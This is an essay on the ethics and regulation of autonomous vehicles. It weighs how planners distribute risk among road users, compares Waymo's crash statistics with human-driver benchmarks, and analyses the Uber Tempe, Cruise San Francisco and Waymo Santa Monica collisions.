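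*Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* applies Rawls's later political philosophy to the problem. Citizens of a democracy hold reasonable but incompatible moral views, so the rules for self-driving cars must in principle be acceptable to all of them, not based on one moral doctrine. In a 2025 book that Hölzer reviewed, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair also want the public to have a say in whom cars save. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) goes further and includes policymakers and society among the parties whose reasons a trajectory should reflect. That is sensible when people are deciding on the rules, but if these parties' reasons also count in choosing each manoeuvre, they may outweigh those of the few people it endangers.

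Even if the public agreed on general principles, engineers would still have much to decide. In the example with two options, suppose the pedestrian has a 10% chance of an injury rated 0.6 under A. Under B, the pedestrian has a 2% chance of the same injury, the cyclist a 2.5% chance of one rated 0.8, and the occupant a 10% chance of one rated 0.3. The maximin term doesn't depend on these probabilities. It uses only the worst possible injury under each option, 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, so it favours A. With equal weights, no responsibility and γ set to 1, this difference outweighs the other terms, and the planner chooses A. It chooses B only if γ is about 17 or more.

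Whether the pedestrian bears all the risk therefore depends on an exponent that hardly any citizens have heard of. The term meant to protect the worst-off also works against the person in the greatest danger. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner in the journal that had published it. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary of the debate, the critics objected that Geisslinger and colleagues had taken some principles out of context, and that the principles can directly oppose each other. A weighted sum always produces an answer when principles conflict, but whether that answer is justified depends on the reasons for the weights.

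The European recommendation offers a better way to involve the public. Citizens can reasonably debate how much more dangerous cycling should be than driving, and a regulator can check the result in injury statistics. Engineers could then adjust the weights until the cars met the target. They would still have to justify how the cars behave in rare situations, which would barely affect the statistics.

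### Small risks and the people who bear them

Suppose self-driving cars pass cyclists ten million times a year and leave them extra room. Each time, an oncoming driver's risk of serious injury rises by one in a million and the cyclist's falls by three in a million. Each year, about ten more drivers and thirty fewer cyclists will be seriously injured. Each pass changes the risks only slightly, but the policy as a whole prevents injuries to some people while causing injuries to others.

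The car does not use the oncoming driver to protect the cyclist, because she would benefit just as much if the opposite lane were empty. An occupant whose car blocks another vehicle to protect someone has a much stronger complaint about being used, because the car cannot provide that protection without putting her in the way. The oncoming driver can complain only that the car has imposed a small risk on him, as drivers do to one another all the time.

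A driver might still ask what he gets in return. Many drivers benefit because they also cycle or have children who do, but some never will. The condition in the European recommendation provides a fairly good answer even for them. If self-driving cars make drivers as a group safer than they are now, a driver can accept slightly less of that improvement so that cyclists can share in it, and still be safer than he was before the cars arrived, unless the roads he uses are an exception.

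This answer is much weaker for the cyclist in option B. Her risk rises from nothing to 0.02 in a single moment, which is twenty thousand times the increase for the oncoming driver. She might have to benefit from the same policy for the rest of her life to make up for it. Sharing is most persuasive for small risks that nearly everyone faces at some time. The larger the risk, the more reason there is to ask whether the car may impose it on her at all. A planner could first give everyone the distance that the duty of care requires, then share out only the remaining risk.

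Geisslinger and colleagues argue that thinking in terms of risk replaces doubtful decisions about life and death with the question of who bears what risk. But the difference disappears as a collision approaches. Half a second before impact, one trajectory may carry a 95% chance of hitting the pedestrian and another a 95% chance of hitting the cyclist. The same cost function selects between them, so whoever chose its weights has in effect chosen the victim. The European experts expected this, and were willing to let a car's behaviour in a dilemma follow from how it distributes risk the rest of the time. Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) rejects four arguments for setting such cases aside, and the planner shows why they are still useful. Hardly anyone could predict whom a car will hit from four terms, three weights and an exponent, as they could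 if its rule were to brake in its lane. A regulator could require manufacturers to run their planners on a published set of cases and disclose what each car does, including any in which it drives towards somebody who was safe.

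## The view that the car must do no more harm than human drivers

A regulator who doesn't want to judge exponents and weights could count injuries instead. On this view, a self-driving fleet meets the duty not to cause harm if it hurts no more people than human drivers would have hurt on the same roads. The view doesn't specify whom a car should hit in a dilemma, so a company may program any behaviour for those cases, provided total injuries stay within that limit.

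The argument for this view starts from the harm that traffic already does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (2026) estimates that about 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. Most journeys will take place with or without self-driving cars, so a pedestrian at the kerb faces danger either way. If the software is less likely to hit her than the driver it replaces, it is hard to see how it has made her worse off. Governments also find this version of the principle the easiest to use, because they already collect crash statistics.

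### What the European and German experts asked for

In the first of their twenty recommendations, Bonnefon and colleagues say manufacturers and operators must ensure that their cars do not increase physical harm, to their users or to others on the road, compared with "an appropriately calculated benchmark based on conventional driving". No category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or people in vehicles, may face greater risk than under that benchmark. The test applies separately to each new model and update, so a company cannot use a good average across its cars to offset a bad version of the software.

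The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had set a similar condition three years earlier. Under its rule 2, authorities may license automated systems only if the systems are expected to cause less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Under rule 3, if the balance is positive, dangers that technology cannot remove are no reason to keep the cars off the road. Rule 2 is in this respect stricter than the European recommendation, which would allow automated cars to cause as much harm as human drivers do. But rule 2 has no separate test for each kind of road user.

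Both groups treated the comparison as a minimum. The European experts called it a "minimal requirement", and rule 2 also sets the aim of reducing harm until there is none. Neither group said that a company fulfils its whole duty by causing less harm than human drivers.

### The crash record so far

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes the largest set of figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

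Waymo's researchers used police reports and official mileage figures from the areas where the cars operate to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. They left out motorways and counted only passenger vehicles. Because crowded districts have more crashes per mile, they weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. They also raised the human figure for injury crashes, since people fail to report about 32% of these to the police, but made no such correction for serious injuries.

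| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

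The intervals show how far chance could have shifted each result, but they treat the human figure as exact, which it isn't. For example, the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave them out for human drivers. This keeps the comparison fair, but the figures will not include a crash like the one in Goodall's example, in which a self-driving car pulls out of a distracted driver's way and the driver then hits a pedestrian.

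*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. It covers Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. Operators then had to report almost any contact to the federal government, including scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from all operators and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Only 22% qualified, even with the doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

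The two studies give different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes, and they used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco data include Oakland. Yet they found 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo, which almost matches the company's figure of 82%. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods could easily have erred in different directions.

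The independent results for pedestrians and cyclists are much less certain. Teoh and colleagues found one pedestrian crash where the human rate would have produced about four, a ratio of 0.24 with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69. They found three cyclist crashes where the human rate would have produced two or three, a ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is too wide to tell whether cyclists were safer or in more danger. Waymo's newer figures, which cover more than five times the distance, suggest that cyclists are much safer.

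In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes across all American operators with human ones. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the figure was 44% for driverless cars with people on board. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap. They help explain why fewer crashes cause injury, but not why there are fewer crashes or why so few of them injure pedestrians. Crashes violent enough to set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

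Empty cars add traffic, which puts other people at risk. But if driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, total injuries would rise only if more than five driverless miles replaced each mile of human driving.

The comparison is impossible for other operators. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) explains that American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Between 2021 and 2024, Cruise had 50 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported and Zoox had 10, but these numbers mean little without the miles driven.

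Jang worked around this by using a language model to sort the operators' crash descriptions by type. Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of the cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes, depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the figure was 0.23 to 0.46. These shares don't measure how often the cars crash, so a fleet could have this mix and still crash twice as often as people do. To apply the first European recommendation, a government would first have to make every operator publish its mileage.

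### Deaths are too rare for a simple comparison

At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce about 3.0 deaths. If deaths occur independently, a fleet exactly as deadly as average traffic would have about a 5% chance of recording no deaths over that distance, e^(−3.0), and about a 20% chance of recording one or none, e^(−3.0) × (1 + 3.0). With one death or none, the fleet would look much safer than average traffic.

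The answer depends somewhat on which rate is used. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. The non-profit National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives its own estimate of 1.12.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of none | Chance of one or none |
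|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.19 | 3.2 | 4% | 17% |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 5% | 20% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 7% | 25% |
| First half of 2026 (National Safety Council) | 1.12 | 3.0 | 5% | 19% |

However, the national rate is a poor benchmark for a city robotaxi. It includes motorways and country roads, and it counts deaths, while fleet statistics count vehicles in fatal crashes. A collision between two cars that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicles. On urban roads comparable to Waymo's, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is twice the national death rate.

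At this rate, 1.1 cases would be expected over the 50 million Waymo miles in their study. They found none, which would happen by chance about a third of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, about six cases would be expected, and the chance of seeing one or none would be under 2%. A count that low would therefore be strong evidence of a lower rate than the urban benchmark, though it could still be luck if compared with the national one.

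Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries. Its method counts a death regardless of who caused it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes a man who was knocked by another car into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A death like this would count against the fleet.

The European demand to test every update makes the problem worse. A new software version would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills less often than average traffic did in 2025. Waymo has driven almost exactly that far with all its versions combined. It mostly pools the data from its versions because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group.

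The test is practical for crashes that injure pedestrians. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have such a crash about once every 2.9 million miles, so a new version could pass after about 9 million miles without one. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week could cover that distance quickly, but a small company might take years. Bonnefon and colleagues expected that conclusive injury statistics could take decades, and wanted companies to also monitor near-collisions, sudden braking and missed traffic lights.

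### When the total falls but pedestrian deaths rise

Suppose traffic in a city kills ten car occupants and five pedestrians a year. After self-driving cars arrive, traffic kills three occupants and seven pedestrians a year. Total deaths have fallen from fifteen to ten, so the balance of risks is positive. But a pedestrian is now 40% more likely to die in traffic, and she gets nothing in return unless she also rides in the cars. She can fairly complain that the self-driving car company made its customers safer by putting her at greater risk.

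The company hardly ever has to choose between preventing seven occupants' deaths and preventing two pedestrians' deaths. It could slow the cars down near crossings, which would keep most of the benefit for occupants and bring pedestrian deaths back to five. If it had no way to do this, the case would be much harder. A defender of the total might argue that five fewer people die overall, and that it would be strange to bring back seven occupants' deaths to prevent two pedestrians' deaths. Under the European recommendation, the cars would still have to stay off the road.

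It is less clear how finely a regulator should divide people into groups. Total pedestrian deaths could fall from five to four while deaths among pedestrians crossing at night rise from one to two. If the groups are small enough, some group will always do worse, even if it is only the residents of one street that robotaxis use as a short cut. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition, that no identifiable group's risk may go up, has the same problem.

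A workable limit would be to cover only groups that the company can identify beforehand and has some way to protect. People who cross at night qualify, because engineers can test how well the cars detect them. So do people who live along the short cut, because the company can send its cars another way. This limit would exclude any group that a statistician could identify only by looking at who was hit.

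### Whether lives saved elsewhere excuse a death

Suppose a fleet prevents 80% of the injuries that human drivers would have caused, but a fault makes its cars misread one type of crossing, and one of them kills a pedestrian at such a crossing. Can the company defend itself by citing the injuries its cars have prevented?

A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients is still at fault for leaving a clamp inside the next one, because saving patients never required leaving it there. Similarly, the fleet's record is a good reason to have the fleet on the road, but it does not excuse the fault, because the company could have repaired the fault and kept all the benefits. For this pedestrian, the relevant comparison is with how the same cars would have behaved without the fault, not with human drivers.

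Some deaths result from a danger that nobody could have removed without giving up the cars. The victim is then more like a person harmed by a vaccine that lowered everyone's risk, a comparison made by Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. The commission's Rule 3 applies only to such cases, because it covers only "technologically unavoidable" risks. The company may still owe the victim's family compensation, but it did not wrong her by running the service.

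### Whether delay is also a way of causing harm

If driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, delaying their introduction leads to more injuries. In Rule 6, the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving accepts that introducing them "may be socially and ethically mandated", though it doubts that a state should force anyone to use them. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

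Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country. Cars that are 10% safer could replace all the human drivers now, and cars that are 90% safer could do so in ten years. Introducing the 10% safer cars now would save 100 lives a year, or 1,000 over the decade, and the better cars could still arrive on schedule.

The weak point is the assumption that the better cars will still arrive on time. If a scandal delayed them, each lost year would mean 800 more deaths, because 100 people would be saved instead of 900. A delay of fifteen months would cancel the whole gain. This worry is realistic, since Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one involving Uber and one involving Cruise, were enough to end both companies' programmes.

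Whether delaying autonomous cars counts as an omission depends on who delays them. A regulator only allows harm that others do, whether it grants or withholds permission, so it seems reasonable for it to compare the total harm under each choice, as long as it protects each group of road users.

A company that has never operated cars is in a different position, because if it waits, it only fails to prevent injuries that other drivers cause, whereas if it goes ahead, its own cars will injure people. On Foot's account, its duty not to injure people is stricter than any duty to rescue them from other drivers, so it can't defend careless driving by pointing out that others drive worse. This stricter duty doesn't forbid the company to start, just as it doesn't forbid an eighteen-year-old to take up driving, but it does require ordinary care as well as a good average safety record.

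A taxi firm that replaces its own human drivers is much closer to Foot's tram driver. Its vehicles will injure some people either way, and it should choose the ones that injure the fewest. If it delays switching to a safer fleet, it continues to do more harm than it has to.

### Careful and competent drivers

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a fleet safe. If drunk drivers cover 2% of the miles and cause 30% of the deaths, everyone else causes 70% of the deaths over 98% of the miles, a rate about 29% below the average. A fleet 20% safer than the average would then still be more dangerous than the average sober driver. The standard would also let a company expose pedestrians to more danger in cities with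 more drunk drivers, which seems wrong.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will apply when they assess whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The wording about drivers resembles the criminal law's definition of careless driving, which is driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

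The fleet that is 20% safer than average could make the roads safer overall and still be less safe than careful drivers. Neither aim distinguishes between groups of road users, so the Act itself does not clearly exclude a fleet that saves occupants while killing more pedestrians. The Statement could add a test for each group.

A regulator would find it difficult to check the higher standard with crash statistics, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, which is needed to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. The main alternative is simulation, which Waymo already uses to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% in the role of the other driver. Those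 results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own model of how the crashes happened.

The British government asked for evidence on the Statement in the summer of 2025 to help prepare a draft, and it must put the Statement before Parliament. It plans to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027. Until the Statement takes effect, "careful and competent" is an instruction to ministers rather than a test for manufacturers.

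Governments agree on common vehicle rules at a United Nations forum in Geneva. The forum's Regulation 157, from 2020, covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. It forbids the system to cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and uses models of a competent and careful driver to determine which collisions are preventable. In January 2026 a working party of the forum approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general, with a similar standard. The draft would require manufacturers to present a structured safety argument for their systems and keep reporting on how the cars perform in use.

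The full forum scheduled its vote for June 2026. Governments then have six months to object before such a regulation takes effect, so it would bind manufacturers from about the start of 2027 at the earliest. The United States belongs to a parallel agreement and would have to write the rules into its own law before they applied to fleets like Waymo's.

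## Whether real collisions present a choice between victims

Crash statistics count the people a fleet injures but don't record whether a car that hit one person could have hit someone else instead. Many engineers think this choice almost never arises. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X laboratory, said in 2016 that the answer to such dilemmas is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Davnall (2019) uses physics to defend this remark in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*.

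David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, went further in August 2026. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), he thinks the trolley problem is a myth because, in theory, a self-driving car can always prevent the accident. Taken literally, this is false, since a Waymo had hit a child in Santa Monica seven months earlier even though it braked hard. Perhaps he meant that a car could always drive slowly enough to stop for anyone who might appear, but it would then have to drive very slowly past every parked van.

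### Braking in a straight line

A car can brake or turn only through its tyres, which grip best while they roll. In Davnall's account, braking and steering share the limited force that the tyres can exert before they slide. A car that swerves either brakes less, and so hits harder, or exceeds that limit and skids. A skidding car may spin and be hit on its side, where it protects the people inside least. Davnall cites figures that put a driver's chance of dying in a 30 mph impact at 3% if the car is hit from the front and 25% if it is hit from the side.

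The car would also need to predict reliably that swerving will help. Its cameras capture a crowd from the side and may miss the people at the back, and a child in the road may jump back onto the pavement just as the car turns that way. Davnall concludes that if no other vehicle is involved, a car that cannot avoid a collision should always brake in a straight line.

Davnall adds the demands of braking and steering together, which overstates the conflict between them because the two forces act at right angles. A car that uses 60% of its grip to turn still has 80% left for braking. But Davnall's conclusion still holds at town speeds. Suppose a car can accelerate at up to 7 m/s² in any direction and has to move 1.2 m sideways to miss a pedestrian in the middle of its path. Even if the tyres respond instantly, moving that far takes about 0.59 s.

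| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer past |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.0 m | 4.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 13.8 m | 8.1 m |
| 100 km/h | 55.1 m | 16.3 m |

At 30 km/h or less, a car that is too close to stop for a pedestrian is also too close to steer around her. At 50 km/h, there is a range of about 6 m in which the car can steer around her but can't stop in time. In the earlier example, the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, and the car has 8 m left after it reacts. It could barely miss her, and only by using almost all its grip to turn. It would then reach the cyclist in the next lane at nearly 50 km/h. If it braked in its lane instead, it would slow to 32 km/h before hitting the pedestrian.

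On a fast road, "always" is too strong. A car doing 100 km/h cannot stop within 40 m, but it can move 1.2 m aside in that distance with a gentle sideways acceleration of only about 1.2 m/s². Davnall's argument also excludes collisions with other vehicles. If a lorry is coming head-on, braking to a halt does little to soften the impact, and Davnall accepts that mounting the kerb could be safer for the car's occupants.

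### Everyday driving and idealised cases

Johannes Himmelreich noticed in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that the usual dilemmas require a car with too little control to avoid a collision, yet enough to choose its victim. The distances in the table suggest that this combination is possible, but only at higher speeds and for a fraction of a second.

Himmelreich would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view, turning across oncoming traffic or getting through a busy junction. Human drivers handle these by feel, but an engineer has to specify how much the car should slow down. Thousands of cars repeat that decision every day, so a small trade-off between safety and journey time can lead to more injuries than any rule for dilemmas.

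For example, a car that fails to stop for a school bus could hurt a child, even though the situation requires no choice between victims. American drivers must stop for a bus that is letting children on or off, because a child may walk out from behind it. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

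One of the four arguments that Keeling rejects in his 2019 paper is that such dilemmas will not occur. His defence of imagined cases works even if they never happen, because one can change a single feature of an idealised case, such as the number of people, and hold everything else constant. A feature that matters in such a case may also matter in deciding how much room to leave a cyclist. Keeling and Himmelreich can both be right, since a dilemma may be good for testing a principle but a poor guide to where cars hurt people. Three collisions that investigators examined closely give some idea of where that harm occurs.

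### Tempe, March 2018

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, was a test vehicle being driven by its software, with a human operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the final seconds before the crash.

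| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | found an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer round it |
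| 1.2 | 43 mph | found a bicycle fully in its lane and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | about 40 mph | ended the pause, sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | handed over as the operator took the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was walking into the car's lane. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A car traveling at 45 mph and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 s without braking. So for about four seconds after the radar first detected her, the car could have avoided her just by braking.

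Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms kept making its cars brake hard. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, and the operator was watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had also decided that if full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software should only sound an alarm and slow gradually. At the speeds the NTSB reported, full braking from 1.2 s before impact would have slowed the car to about 17 mph when it hit the pedestrian, instead of 39. On Tefft's averages for pedestrians, that would have cut the risk of death from nearly one in two to less than one in ten.

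The car did not face a choice between victims. Considered alone, it failed by omission, because it did not brake. But Uber's engineers had deliberately programmed it to wait, and not to soften a collision it could no longer prevent. Those instructions are hard to describe as merely allowing something to happen. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

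The second instruction gives Keeling's side some support. Uber did have to decide in advance what a car should do when it is certain to hit someone, and the company decided badly. But Uber could have found the mistake by considering the simplest case, with one car and one pedestrian.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why. From Exponent's findings and press reports, the sequence was as follows:

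1. Before anyone was hurt, the Cruise car correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and a human-driven car near her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.
2. The human-driven car hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path.
3. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, a speed that Smart Cities Dive takes from the technical analysis, and stopped.
4. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and started a manoeuvre to pull over.
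5. The car drove on for 20 feet with the woman pinned underneath, as Fortune (2024) describes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles put its speed at about 7 mph.

The woman survived with severe injuries. The first impact and the dragging raise different questions.

The Cruise car may have been unable to avoid the first impact once the pedestrian was in its path. At 18.6 mph (30 km/h), it needed about 5 m to stop, plus about 4 m if it took half a second to react. If she landed closer than 9 m, it could not have stopped in time, nor could it have steered round her at that speed if she was in the middle of its path. Most of the blame for this impact falls on the driver whose car threw her there. But the Cruise car was already tracking her in the road and the other car heading towards her, and a cautious driver might have slowed down at the sight. The software could have slowed the car because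 a person was standing in traffic, without predicting that the other car would throw her sideways.

The car could easily have avoided dragging the woman by staying where it had stopped, though this would have blocked a lane. Exponent traced the decision to move to three errors, which Carrier Management (2024) lists. The software failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was.

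The car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that a self-driving car must reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The definition is narrower than the name suggests because it concerns reducing the risk of a crash. It does not require the car to compare every way it might hurt somebody, such as by driving over a person who is already lying on the ground.

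Pulling over is often sensible. A car that stops in a busy lane after a scrape can cause a second collision or block an ambulance, and people in San Francisco had complained for more than a year about stranded Cruise cars. So Cruise had reasons, including safety, to clear the lane quickly. But the designers didn't require the car to be sure enough that nobody was underneath. Staying put unnecessarily delays traffic for a few minutes, whereas moving could kill someone trapped under the car. A car that may have hit a person should therefore remain still until it has good evidence that moving is safe, and "no pedestrian detected" is poor evidence just after a pedestrian has disappeared from view.

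Several of the car's sensors registered signs of something beneath it, but the software didn't combine them. Remote staff apparently realised almost at once that the car was dragging someone, but it had begun to move before they could assess the scene. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars the following month. In the recall file NHTSA published, the company stated that with the update the car "would have remained stationary".

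Of the three collisions, the dragging is the clearest case of a car acting rather than failing to act. A driver who fails to brake can be said to let a car roll on, but this car started moving from rest and further injured someone it had already hurt. Woollard's account, on which doing harm means intruding on another person's body, covers this case. A ban on steering harm onto anyone and the aim of least total harm would both rule it out too. None of these principles would have helped, because the software had no record of a person under the car. The duty not to cause harm therefore has to include a duty to find out who is in the way before moving.

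Afterwards, Cruise told some regulators that the car had hit the woman and stopped, but not that it had then moved off. Cruise later acknowledged that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because of this omission. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the woman received a settlement of roughly $10 million, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

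A collision in Miami Beach in July 2026 began in much the same way. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report to NHTSA. A Waymo was moving slowly to give way to a pedestrian when another car pulled out of a parking space, and the Waymo stopped. The other car then made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle flew into the front of the Waymo. The cyclist was seriously hurt. Unlike the Cruise car, the Waymo had stopped before anybody was thrown towards it, and it added nothing to the injuries.

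### Santa Monica, January 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, then drove north, empty, past a queue of five vehicles near the school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and ran across the road, passing between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

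This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (March 2026), which relies on video from the car and a school camera. In a statement that WHMI quotes, the police added that the student had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard.

Waymo had published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), within days. The company stated that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. It claimed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

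The 14 mph figure came from a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", which Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes. The model measures reaction time from the moment something violates the driver's expectations, such as a child suddenly appearing. This reaction time varies because people respond faster to a sudden danger than to one that builds up slowly. A second model then simulates the braking or steering. Waymo fitted NIEON to recordings of near-crashes in which the drivers were looking at the danger. Kusano (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, notes that real drivers cannot match the model's constant attention. In simulations of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software prevented 75%.

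So the model is a demanding test of reactions, and the figure for Santa Monica is believable. If the car and the imagined human brake equally hard, each one's braking distance is proportional to the drop in its speed squared. That drop is 17² − 6² = 253 for the Waymo and 17² − 14² = 93 for the human, so the human brakes over a little more than a third of the Waymo's distance. If both brake at 7 m/s², the human starts braking about 0.3 s later.

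But in the comparison, the human is also driving at 17 mph. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so a car going 15 mph would have stopped in the distance the Waymo took to slow from 17 to 6 (15² = 225, which is less than 17² − 6² = 253). A human who reacted 0.3 s later than the Waymo would also have stopped in time from about 12 mph. The speeds are rounded, so these results are approximate, but a slightly slower car would probably not have touched her, even if its driver had reacted later.

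Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made essentially this objection without the arithmetic. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a model that starts when the child becomes visible cannot show whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. Children ordinarily step out between vehicles when parents are dropping them off. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos or taken another route. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

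Waymo's research supports him. When the company reconstructed the fatal crashes from Chandler, its software prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable ones without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another vehicle turn. If anticipation can prevent so many crashes, a comparison that ignores it omits much of what makes a driver safe.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver, which can also represent a driver who avoids danger before it becomes urgent. The 14 mph figure came from the older model, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). The new model might give a fairer comparison if Waymo ran it from the moment the car turned into the street. Much would depend on what the simulated driver expects. Schumann, Engström and colleagues, who developed the method, describe it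 in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025). Their simulated driver assumes that others will follow the rules of the road until there is evidence that they won't, but it also prefers to keep a safety margin. Near a school, that assumption would let it drive on, while the preference for a margin would slow it down. The tests so far don't show which would prevail, because all three involved other vehicles and no pedestrians.

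The girl came from the car's left, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost got past it. Of the three collisions, this one comes closest to presenting a choice between victims. If the empty car had steered left, it might have missed her and hit the queue of stopped vehicles. The people in them were better protected than she was, but other children may have been climbing out. The car would also have had to predict, in well under a second, that she would keep running. Braking hard in its lane is easy to defend compared with swerving. It is more useful to ask whether 17 mph was a suitable speed.

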